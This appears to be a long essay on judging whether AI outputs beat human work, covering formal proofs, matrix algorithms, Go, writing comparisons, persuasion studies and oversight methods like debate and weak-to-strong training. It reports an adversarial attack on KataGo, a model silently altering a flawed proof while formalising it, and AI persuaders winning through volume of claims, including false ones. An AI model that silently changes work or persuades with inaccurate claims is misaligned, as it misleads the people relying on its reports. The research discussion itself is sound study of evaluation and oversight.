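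| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

The official run cost about \$20,000, or \$10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost more than \$220,000, or about \$44,000 for each of the five solutions, because 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced none.

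Problem 1 is the one about sets with distinct totals. Let $n$ be the number of elements in such a set and $N$ the largest of them. For the powers of two, $N=2^{n-1}$, so $N/2^n$ is 1/2. Erdős conjectured that this ratio can never fall below some fixed positive number. The best construction by a person had brought it down to 0.22002 for large sets. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for every $\epsilon>0$ there are arbitrarily large sets with

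$$N\leq\epsilon\,2^n.$$

The ratio can therefore be as small as one likes, but the proof does not show how large a set each value of $\epsilon$ requires.

This is a very clear case of an output beating all earlier human work, because many people had tried to improve the existing record and checking the new result didn't depend on opinion. A solution to an arbitrary open problem would be weaker evidence. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. If hardly anybody has tried to prove a conjecture, a valid proof may be one that other people could have found with little effort.

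### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family represents one correctly solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%.

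Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims.

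In the weeks that followed, independent mathematicians assessed only parts of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expected most results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

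Bloom's list is a firmer measure of what the release achieved, because he had chosen the problems two months earlier and OpenAI could not decide afterwards which ones were important. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through the October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page. Two months earlier, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre in total.

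Sutherland also called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Those failures matter for judging the model, because 300 solutions could have come from 400 attempts or from 4,000. But a formally verified proof is valid however many attempts failed before it.

### Does the checked theorem match the claim?

A checker establishes only that the formal statement it is given is true. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what people intended. Erdős problem 741, for example, refers to the "density" of a set of numbers without saying which of several definitions applies. In an earlier project, an AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean. The other 50 came from a public library.

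The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example with the polynomial

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1,$$

which is never negative for $x\geq-1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. At $x=0$ that product is −1, although $p(0)=1$. Astra silently used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the original argument is still wrong.

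Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth \$1 million each, asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down after starting from smooth conditions. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs $m+5$, and its bound is proved differently. Another estimate in the paper also differs from its Lean version.

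None of this shows the solution is wrong. Hansen told reporters he thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem as "apparently" solved and said the proof still had to be examined. But a mathematician who wants to build on a lemma in the paper cannot rely on the Lean proof to guarantee that lemma.

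Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. *Unit* (2026), which describes another proof checker, suggests a more modest remedy, in which authors write a detailed informal proof and match its named definitions, lemmas and steps to those in the formal version so that readers can inspect the correspondence.

People sometimes disagree about whether a formal theorem answers the original question. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month while checking it. When they released it, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejected the claim that it solves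 half of the problem. He wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mostly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the text. That agreement cannot show whether the text constructs the theory physicists care about.

### A measured record: multiplying matrices

Algorithms can be compared by counting the operations they use. Multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, in the usual way takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers if the matrices are 2-by-2 and 64 if they are 4-by-4. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes $7\times7=49$ multiplications.

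In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. An evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications.

Anyone can verify this with elementary algebra. Write the 16 entries of the first matrix as $a_i$, those of the second as $b_j$ and those of their product as $c_k$. The algorithm computes 48 products, each the product of a weighted sum of the $a_i$ and a weighted sum of the $b_j$, and then combines them into the $c_k$. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the weights in these three steps, the algorithm is correct when

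$$\sum_{r=1}^{48}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}=T_{ijk}$$

for every $i$, $j$ and $k$, where $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if $a_ib_j$ belongs in $c_k$ and 0 otherwise. That makes $16^3=4{,}096$ equations. A computer can check them all exactly in a moment, although finding weights that satisfy them had taken decades.

Whether 48 multiplications is a record depends on what kinds of entries the method must handle. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 in 1970, but it requires that $xy=yx$ for all entries. That holds for numbers but not, in general, for matrices, so his method can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices split into blocks, as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's record is for methods that work on blocks and allow complex numbers. Other researchers soon found a method with 48 multiplications that doesn't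 need complex numbers.

The count also doesn't measure how useful the algorithm is. Replacing 49 multiplications with 48 saves about 2% of them each time the method is applied. Repeated use on large matrices reduces the growth in work from about $n^{2.807}$ to $n^{2.792}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Theorists have known methods with exponents below 2.4 for decades, but these are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice. Additions and moving data through memory also take time, so an algorithm with fewer multiplications can be slower.

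Novikov and colleagues also reported AlphaEvolve's success rate across the more than 50 mathematical problems they tried. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth.

### Contests: superhuman Go programs

A Go program can show its strength by winning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Five games are weak statistical evidence, because a player has a $6/32$, or 19%, chance of winning at least four of them against an equal opponent. The following winter, a stronger version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. The chance of doing that against equal opponents is about 1 in $10^{18}$.

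Professional Go players also made significantly better decisions after these superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals also began to play more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more strongly linked with good play. This suggests that the programs had found ideas that people could learn and use. But the study scored moves with a Go program, so part of the improvement may only show that professionals had begun to play more like Go programs.

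Contests are usually summarised with Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley–Terry model to players instead of answers. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent. The ratings place all players on a single line from weak to strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. That win rate would put the program about 600 Elo points above KataGo, yet ordinary amateurs can beat it, so it does not fit on the line.

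Their program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. The researchers found another attack that got KataGo to end the game too early under the rules used for computer play. It was easier to dismiss as a technicality, because human players would have counted the final position as a win for KataGo. The ring attack works in ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

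KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others, and newly trained attackers beat all three. So the match results show that Go programs beat the best people who play normally, but not that the programs are strong against every opponent. A few thousand more games against professionals would not have revealed the weakness.

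### When the checks are wrong

A check can reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the task's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which can make scores too high. It concluded that the set was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

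Answer keys have similar problems. FrontierMath, an older Epoch AI collection, contains very difficult problems whose known answers a program can compare with a model's. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A month later it removed two problems from a separate collection of open problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough at identifying correct solutions. In that collection, a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

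False acceptances are a greater threat to a claim that a model has beaten all human work, because the model can make so many attempts. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, by the same formula as for pass@$k$. So when a verifier can make mistakes, the number of failed attempts affects how much we should trust a success. Lean is far more reliable than most verifiers. Epoch AI assumes that Lean contains some bugs but expects false acceptances to be extremely rare.

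### A standard of proof

To show that an output is better than any human example, a developer should meet four requirements:

1. Name the best human result and say when people achieved it.
2. Fix the measure, including its rules and conditions, before judging the output.
3. Have someone independent run the check and confirm that it tests the intended claim.
4. Search for earlier human results that are as good or better.

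The last requirement is easy to neglect. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found existing papers he had missed. Unpublished work can matter too. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. That dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the theorem is true.

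Astra's disproof of problem 1 meets all four requirements. The earlier record was 0.22002, the measure was the ratio in Erdős's conjecture, Epoch AI ran the check with software from Lean's developers, and a specialist had followed the problem's literature. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications also qualify if the claim includes the conditions that exclude Waksman's method. The Go programs qualify if the claim is limited to matches against people who play normally. An OpenAI manuscript without a Lean proof does not qualify until independent experts have checked its argument. Even with a Lean proof, somebody needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

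Meeting this standard shows that an output beats the best existing human example, but not that people could never do better. The comparison also applies only to the quality that the check measures. While studying Astra's disproof of problem 1, Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space, and found that version more natural. Lean would accept a correct formal version of either argument, so its check doesn't show which is more natural.

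## Who can judge that an output is better when no such check exists?

Bloom could say which version of the disproof he found more natural, but no program could confirm his judgement. Often, no program can judge a whole output either. No proof checker, count or match result settles whether one short story, business plan or research paper is better than another. People have to judge, and they face two separate difficulties.

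Two well-informed readers can disagree about which version of a poem is better without either being mistaken, because there may be no agreed fact about it. A plan to reorganise a hospital will either shorten the waiting list or not, but a judge who reads the plan may know too little to tell which. A more expert judge helps with the hospital plan but may not settle the disagreement about the poem. Some outputs, such as research papers, raise both difficulties, because reviewers can overlook mistakes and also differ about which correct results matter.

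### Blind comparisons of human and AI writing

The usual test for writing is a blind comparison, in which a reader picks the better of two texts without knowing which is by a person and which is by a model. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a large test of this kind. Human writers and AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual professional degree in creative writing. The judges were 28 MFA-trained readers, who had also written the human excerpts but never judged their own, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online.

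To produce the AI excerpts, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means readers favoured the AI text. For the fine-tuned model, it also gives the estimated share of comparisons that the AI text won.

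| AI text and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

These ratios look more dramatic than the shares because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If the AI text has a 74% win rate, those odds are about 2.8 to 1 and 1 to 2.8, so the ratio is roughly 8.

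With ordinary prompting, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the AI writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same reversal as percentages. Expert judges chose the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% afterwards, while a group of 131 lay judges preferred the AI text both times.

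The judges' written reasons help explain the split. Lay judges often praised a text for being easier to follow or for its emotional effect. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. They also disliked habits typical of AI prose, especially clichés. Fine-tuning removed many of these habits, and an AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

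General readers also agreed with each other much less than MFA-trained readers did. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted texts, it was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Most of the general readers' choices favoured the AI, but knowing one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's.

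Other studies show a similar divide. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists experiments in which lay readers preferred AI poems even to poems by canonical authors such as Shakespeare. In other experiments it lists, literary critics consistently preferred human writing, for example ranking stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The paper also groups readers by what they respond to. The group of mostly lay readers gave more weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary.

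None of these results shows that AI has produced better literature than the best in print. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the human texts were imitations by skilled writers in their twenties and thirties, not pages by Atwood or Rushdie. The fine-tuned model also had an unusual advantage at imitation because it had trained on everything the imitated author had written. A 450-word excerpt cannot show whether a writer can sustain a plot. The result does show that a model can beat trained writers at a page-long task they know well, as judged by people with the same training.

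Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI texts. Some began to doubt their own taste. Others decided that good writing depends on the process and intention behind it, so a text can lose value when the reader learns where it came from. A blind comparison excludes that kind of value by design, and the votes alone cannot show whether these writers are right or are rationalising. If they are right, the comparison leaves out part of what makes writing good, but if they are rationalising, it prevents their pride from affecting the verdict.

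### When preference rewards ease or volume

Even when a text's content can be checked, people may prefer it for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 text conversations in which a person or an AI model tried to change somebody's mind, usually about a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

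The advantage came largely from volume. In the first experiment, the models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. People also rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, by nearly 12 points on each scale. So people judged quality partly by quantity.

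Listeners showed no sign of filtering out false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard more accurate ones. These are correlations, so they do not prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones.

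In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

A panel asked to choose the better of two reports could make the same mistake and reward the one with more claims, and a reward model fitted to the panel's choices would learn to do the same. Researchers can reduce the risk by limiting both texts to the same length, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, and by having someone else check the facts. They can also ask people again later, because an opinion formed during a fluent conversation is weak evidence of what the same person will think next year. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk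 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Hume's qualified judges and the test of time

The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed both remedies, better judges and more time, in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He accepted that beauty exists in readers' minds and not in the poem, but he still thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. He therefore defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good critics. Such a critic has good sense, a delicate perception of small details, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

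Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other finds a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that the two men could perceive something the others could not, though it doesn't prove whether the wine was good. Developers can test judges similarly by planting a known flaw in some texts and giving more weight to the judges who find it.

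Hume's other test was whether admiration for a work lasts. A bad writer may be popular for a while because of fashion or powerful friends, but Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris and London. Admiration that survives such changes is unlikely to depend on a particular language, religion or government.

By these criteria, the MFA-trained readers were better judges than the general readers. They had more practice, had compared more works and agreed with one another more often, and the blind design removed prejudice for or against AI. But they all lived in the United States and most had attended similar programmes, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared education. Hume's critics have also objected that his account is circular, because good works are those that good critics admire and good critics are those who admire good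 works. Hume's answer was that practice, good sense and freedom from prejudice are facts about a person that others can establish without first agreeing on which poems are good. He also accepted that some differences in taste cannot be settled, since a good critic may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

A more serious objection to using these tests on AI is that both assume people can appreciate the work. Suppose a model writes a poem whose effect depends on thousands of echoes between lines hundreds of pages apart. No critic could remember them all, however long they practised, and readers would not go on reading the poem for centuries. Nor could we judge the poem by appealing, as a philosopher might, to imaginary critics with perfect memories and unlimited time to reflect, because nobody can consult them.

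People can learn to appreciate some work that at first seems strange, as Go professionals did with moves from superhuman programs. When they can't, the objection that humans may not recognise better work matters more for practical work than for poetry. If beauty exists only in readers' responses, a poem that no human can respond to is not a better poem for humans. But a hospital plan may shorten the waiting list even if no human can understand it, and critics would then be wrong to reject it.

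### Consistency checks

When a judge cannot tell whether an answer is right, it may still be possible to catch two answers that cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. The tester chooses related inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ and a rule of the form

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)\ \Longrightarrow\ Q\big(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n)\big),$$

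where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to $x$, $P$ is a relation between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that the correct answers must then satisfy. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, for example, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

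Their main test used Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting a position doesn't affect either player's chances, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Playing the only legal move should not change the rating either, but among 400,000 positions from real games, it changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of cases. In one game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

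Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers looked deliberately for positions where Leela failed, instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many of the largest failures. Testing only random cases can therefore make a strong model look more consistent than it is.

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts, whose correctness nobody could yet know. They asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. On a scale of violations from 0 to 1, 10.9% of the pairs missed by more than 0.2. So did 12.5% of questions asked in several wordings, and 16% of forecasts for quantities that can only move one way, such as the world record for the 100 metres. The failure rate rose to 58.8% for groups of four questions that had to satisfy Bayes' rule,

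$$P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A).$$

The first figure fell to 2.9% when the model was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. Training a model to pass one check therefore may not make it more consistent in general.

In one test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record.

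These language models date from 2023, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method's main limit, which applies to any model, is that consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule perfectly without knowing anything about the questions. Likewise, a bail model that refused everybody would never favour a defendant with a worse record. Consistency checks can expose a bad judge or a bad answer, but they can't show which of two consistent plans is better.

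### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some problems are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be certain that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. For each multiple-choice question with $K$ options, the tester picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option, which the researchers call a complementary label.

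Suppose there are four options. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so the two coincide a third of the time. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the model avoids the option ruled out, its accuracy $A$ follows from

$$A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

A model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is therefore right about $3\times 0.9-2=70\%$ of the time, and we can estimate this without anyone knowing the correct answer to any of those questions.

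This weaker information costs more labels. To match the precision of $n$ known answers, a tester needs

$$\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

complementary labels. For four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is almost four times as many. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers, using those answers to simulate the specialists. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the ruled-out options alone gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the ruled-out options gave 10.8%, with a very wide margin of error, and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. They also used this kind of score to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining model calls. The resulting systems beat the hand-designed ones they tried on questions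 in science, mathematics and medicine.

The method depends on specialists being reliably right when they reject an option, as the simulated ones always were. If a real cardiologist wrongly ruled out an unusual heart condition, a correct diagnosis by the model would be counted as a mistake. The formula also multiplies errors, so with four options an error of two percentage points in $q$ becomes six in the estimated accuracy. Finally, the method needs a fixed list of options that includes the right answer. A cardiologist can reject "heart disease", but there is no equivalent list of all possible hospital plans, and any list people wrote would leave out a plan better than anything they had thought of.

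### Debate between models

A judge who cannot check a 300-page hospital plan may still be able to check one sentence of it. Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, relies on this. One model defends the plan and another attacks it. If the attacker claims that the plan leaves the night shift without an anaesthetist, for example, the defender can point to page 212, and the judge can read that page. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, the judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the rest of the plan.

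In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about long stories. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a judge who could not read it chose between them. A program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker models acted as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

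The judges in that experiment lacked information, but they could understand every passage that a debater showed them. A judge of superhuman work may be unable to follow the decisive step even after seeing it. Later in 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

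Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners barely noticed false claims and were swayed by the number of claims. This shows how much a judge in a debate would depend on the opponent to point out errors. It does not show that debate fails, because those conversations had no opponent. Debate would also miss a mistake that both models share, since neither would raise it, and a flaw spread thinly over the whole plan, since the judge could not see it by reading a single page. Where there is no fact about which poem is better, a debate can only show which side argued more effectively.

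### Training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels

A further method accepts that the judge will make mistakes and tries to train a model that does not copy them. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model plays the part of the human judge and labels a set of examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then compare the student with the same strong model trained on correct labels. The usual measure is the share of the gap recovered,

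$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak judge}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak judge}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the model trained on correct labels. If the weak judge scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weak model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered more when the researchers changed the loss to let it keep confident answers that contradicted the weak labels. One explanation is that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only had to show which task to do, and random mistakes in them mostly cancelled out, as the weak chess players' blunders did. But GPT-4 recovered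 only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the closest of the three kinds of task tested to judging open-ended work.

Researchers have since turned to automating the search for better methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 project in which AI agents working in parallel improved this kind of training and reportedly did better than a limited human effort. The agents could measure their progress because a program could score their results.

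A hospital with no record of which plans worked could not calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, or even tell whether it has passed its teacher, because nobody knows the ceiling without correct labels. The method is also weakest where the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. If the judge always prefers the longer of two plans, a capable student can easily learn that rule, which will raise its agreement with the judge.

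### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Researchers can also ask the people who know a problem best to judge the output. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the central question of a research paper that its authors had written but not yet made public, then asked those authors to review the result. The agents could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

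The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One concerned the personas of language models, and the other a way to detect when a model meets data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 for model calls, rented processors and full internet access. The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept").

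The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers objected to the agents' judgement. The agent working on unfamiliar data, for example, tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents started with ideas the authors considered reasonable, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests and spent the remaining time documenting negative results. Each used less than half of its budget for model calls.

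The agents also had an AI reviewer, which read each draft as a conference referee would. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the authors' criticisms, including the leap from six failed signals to a general conclusion. But it listed serious flaws beside trivial ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this evidence cannot show that models can already judge research better than they can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

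The human reviewers had the practice and experience that Hume wanted in a judge, but not the freedom from prejudice. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They consider the papers too weak for such biases to have changed the verdict, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures. Two papers are too few to represent all AI research, and the team plans to test newer models.

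Blind review also has problems. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An AI company could also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Shadow evaluations avoid both problems, but they work best when the output is clearly worse than the experts' own. If an agent had found a better approach than the experts did, they might not have recognised it.

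### Executive decisions

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) applied expert judgement on a larger scale. Their company, Sovrano AI, recruited 47 professionals, who wrote 413 business problems based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the problem if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

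Fable 5, the best of six models, solved 56.9% of the problems, followed by GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. The authors wrote answers to 33 of the problems, which the graders judged blind. Their answers solved 92.4% of these problems, and the graders ranked them above every model's answer 74% of the time.

That comparison favours the humans in two ways. Each problem had to be rewritten until an automatic test showed that a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the checklists, so their score of 94.9% on them is unsurprising. The gap in general quality was much smaller, with the experts scoring 4.33 and Fable 5 scoring 4.15 on almost the same problems. A plan that the checklist's writer had not thought of could lose marks for missing items, even if it would have worked better.

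The graders often disagreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between two graders it was 0.34, so, ignoring ties, they ordered a given pair of answers the same way about 67% of the time. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed more closely with individual graders, at 0.47. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the AI judge exaggerating the differences between good and bad models, but exaggeration alone cannot raise $\tau$, which depends only on the order. The AI judge may instead have been less erratic than a single person, which would raise its agreement with every grader without necessarily making it right.

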